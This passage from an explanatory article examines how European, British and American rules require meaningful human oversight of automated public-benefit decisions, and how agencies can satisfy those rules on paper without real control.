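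The ruling matters for public services when one body produces a score and another acts on it. It applies less directly to an official who uses her own agency's model, and the court did not define how much reliance is "strong". The agency's records could give some evidence of how much she relies on the score. If only 38% of flags are right, an official who investigates properly will clear about six in ten, so one who upholds nearly all of them is probably letting the score decide.

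Britain changed its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". When judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

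The word "meaningful" makes it harder to defend a decision that an official signed without reading the file. But the Act doesn't specify how much time, information or authority makes involvement meaningful, and it lets ministers settle some of this later in regulations. The safeguards let a claimant challenge a decision after the agency has made it, but they don't give a general right to keep receiving money during the challenge.

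### Guidance for American federal agencies

The White House budget office set rules for American federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. They must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply.

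This duty to stop is firmer than much of the European wording, but agencies can avoid it in several ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if it would seriously impede critical work. The agency also decides whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, and officials have already used that test to take some systems out of the high-impact category. The memorandum binds federal agencies, but states run many benefits, so it would not have directly governed the Texas system that refused Robert Austin food stamps. The constitutional right to a hearing does apply to states.

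### When paperwork replaces control

Agencies can comply with many of these duties mainly by writing documents, which can leave serious risks neglected. In the British toolkit, for example, teams score each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact. A catastrophic harm with a probability below 5% scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a negligible harm that is almost certain. The toolkit allows teams to weight the scores, but a busy team that ranks risks by score may spend its time on the negligible harm.

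Writing assessments also leaves staff less time to check claims. If an annual assessment took 150 hours, staff could have done 300 half-hour reviews in that time. The EU's amendment was partly a response to such burdens, which had turned out heavier than lawmakers expected. Some of its cuts seem harmless, such as avoiding duplicate assessments. The delay is worse for claimants, because it postpones the duties on assigning trained overseers and suspending systems, as well as the paperwork.

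Without a record of who overrode which flag and why, a supervisor can't see that officials keep clearing the same kind of claim. Outsiders need records too. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, if they need it for their work.

The useful documents commit the agency to something that an outsider can check. An agency that promises only "appropriate human oversight" in its assessment can keep that promise with almost any staffing. If it instead promises 30 minutes per flagged claim, an audit of 400 unflagged claims a month and a pause if precision falls below 30%, an auditor could check the staff rota, the audit results and the date on which the model stopped.
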